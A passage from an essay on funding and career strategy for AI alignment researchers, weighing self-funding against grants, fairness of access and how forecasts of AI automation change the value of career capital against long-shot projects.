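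But a self-funded researcher can also be wrong for three years without anyone telling them. Funders presumably reject bad ideas more often than good ones, and a rejection with reasons can be useful, as Byrnes found when the Long-Term Future Fund told him what his application lacked. Self-funding also gives employers no outside opinion of the work, so a recruiter can't distinguish three years of serious research from three years off. A self-funded researcher therefore has even more reason than a grantee to put work online and find a regular critic.

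Relying on people with savings favours those who have worked in well-paid industries or whose families can support them, and makes it much harder for people with children or in countries with low salaries to take part. Richard Möhn gave up soon after his funding ran out.

The unfairness also affects the research, because if only one in five people capable of a long shot can afford one, the field loses most of its possible attempts. Those who remain are likely to have similar backgrounds, many of them in software and machine learning, and so may share blind spots. Their failures would then be correlated, as in the example of 100 projects that all rest on one idea. This is speculation, since nobody has surveyed how self-funded alignment researchers choose their problems.

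A funder can take an applicant's savings into account. A grant to someone who could have paid their own way mostly saves that person money, while the same grant to someone without savings pays for an attempt that wouldn't otherwise happen. Someone without savings also needs pay while winding up the work and looking for a job. On a grant of $50,000 a year, three extra months cost $12,500. Without that money, the funder would be moving the risk onto the person least able to bear it.

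People without savings or a grant can sometimes persuade an organisation to create a job for them. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo mentions a friend who had worked at four leading alignment organisations, in jobs that did not exist until she suggested they hire someone with her skills. This is one anecdote about someone whose skills those organisations wanted, and a theorist whose last project had failed would find it harder to persuade them.

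### If AI soon does the research

These arguments all depend on a career being worth protecting for decades, which some people in the field doubt. In 2026 Christiano was planning for a period that ends when broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers redundant. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. If research jobs may not last, the thin record that a long shot can leave seems to matter much less.

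Suppose three years of safe work would give a researcher a career advantage worth $10,000 a year for 30 years, or $300,000. If there is a 15% chance each year that AI makes the advantage worthless, its expected value falls to about $56,000, a loss of 81%. A long shot that takes four years also loses value because it may finish too late, but it has a 52% chance of finishing in time ($0.85^4$). Expecting AI to arrive soon therefore reduces the value of the career advantage much more than the value of the bet, unless the bet is very slow.

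Ngo made a related point in *AGI safety career advice*. He thought PhD students should choose a supervisor who would be excited about work relevant to alignment, because a PhD takes a long time and advanced AI might come soon. Otherwise, they might spend the whole useful period preparing for it.

The first reply is that such forecasts are uncertain, and a career also has to work if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks the advantage is equally likely to last five years or the full 30. On average, it then lasts 17.5 years and is worth $175,000, more than half its original value. Someone who stakes everything on the five-year forecast and turns out to be wrong has perhaps 25 years of working life left and a CV that few employers know how to evaluate.

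Even if AI takes over much of the work, some kinds of career capital could lose less value than others. Braun estimated that better tools alone could speed up his research three to five times. Two months later he wrote that the estimate had been biased by his work at the time, which involved trying many small variations and running quick experiments with clear measurements. Once he moved from toy models to real ones, he had to think harder about which variants made sense and wait longer for less clear results. He then guessed that 6 to 12 months of progress in tools would give a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times.

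These are one researcher's guesses, and AI systems have improved since he made them. But the guesses suggest that skill at running quick experiments will lose value sooner than skill at deciding what to try. Working on a long shot might give a researcher some practice at making those decisions, if someone tells them when they choose badly.

AI progress could also be a reason to postpone a long shot. If AI systems can search for a formal definition of a goal much faster in three years' time, they might then do in a few weeks what would take Ruth three years now. But they may need someone who already knows which definitions fail and why, and Ruth's notes would be useful to them if clear enough to follow. That would give her a reason to write the notes up properly even if no employer ever read them.

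Career capital includes savings, which may become more valuable if research jobs disappear, because there may be no salary to go back to. A researcher who expects automation soon therefore has less reason to collect publications and more reason to save money. The more convinced researchers are that their jobs are about to end, the harder it is to justify spending the last of their savings on a long shot.
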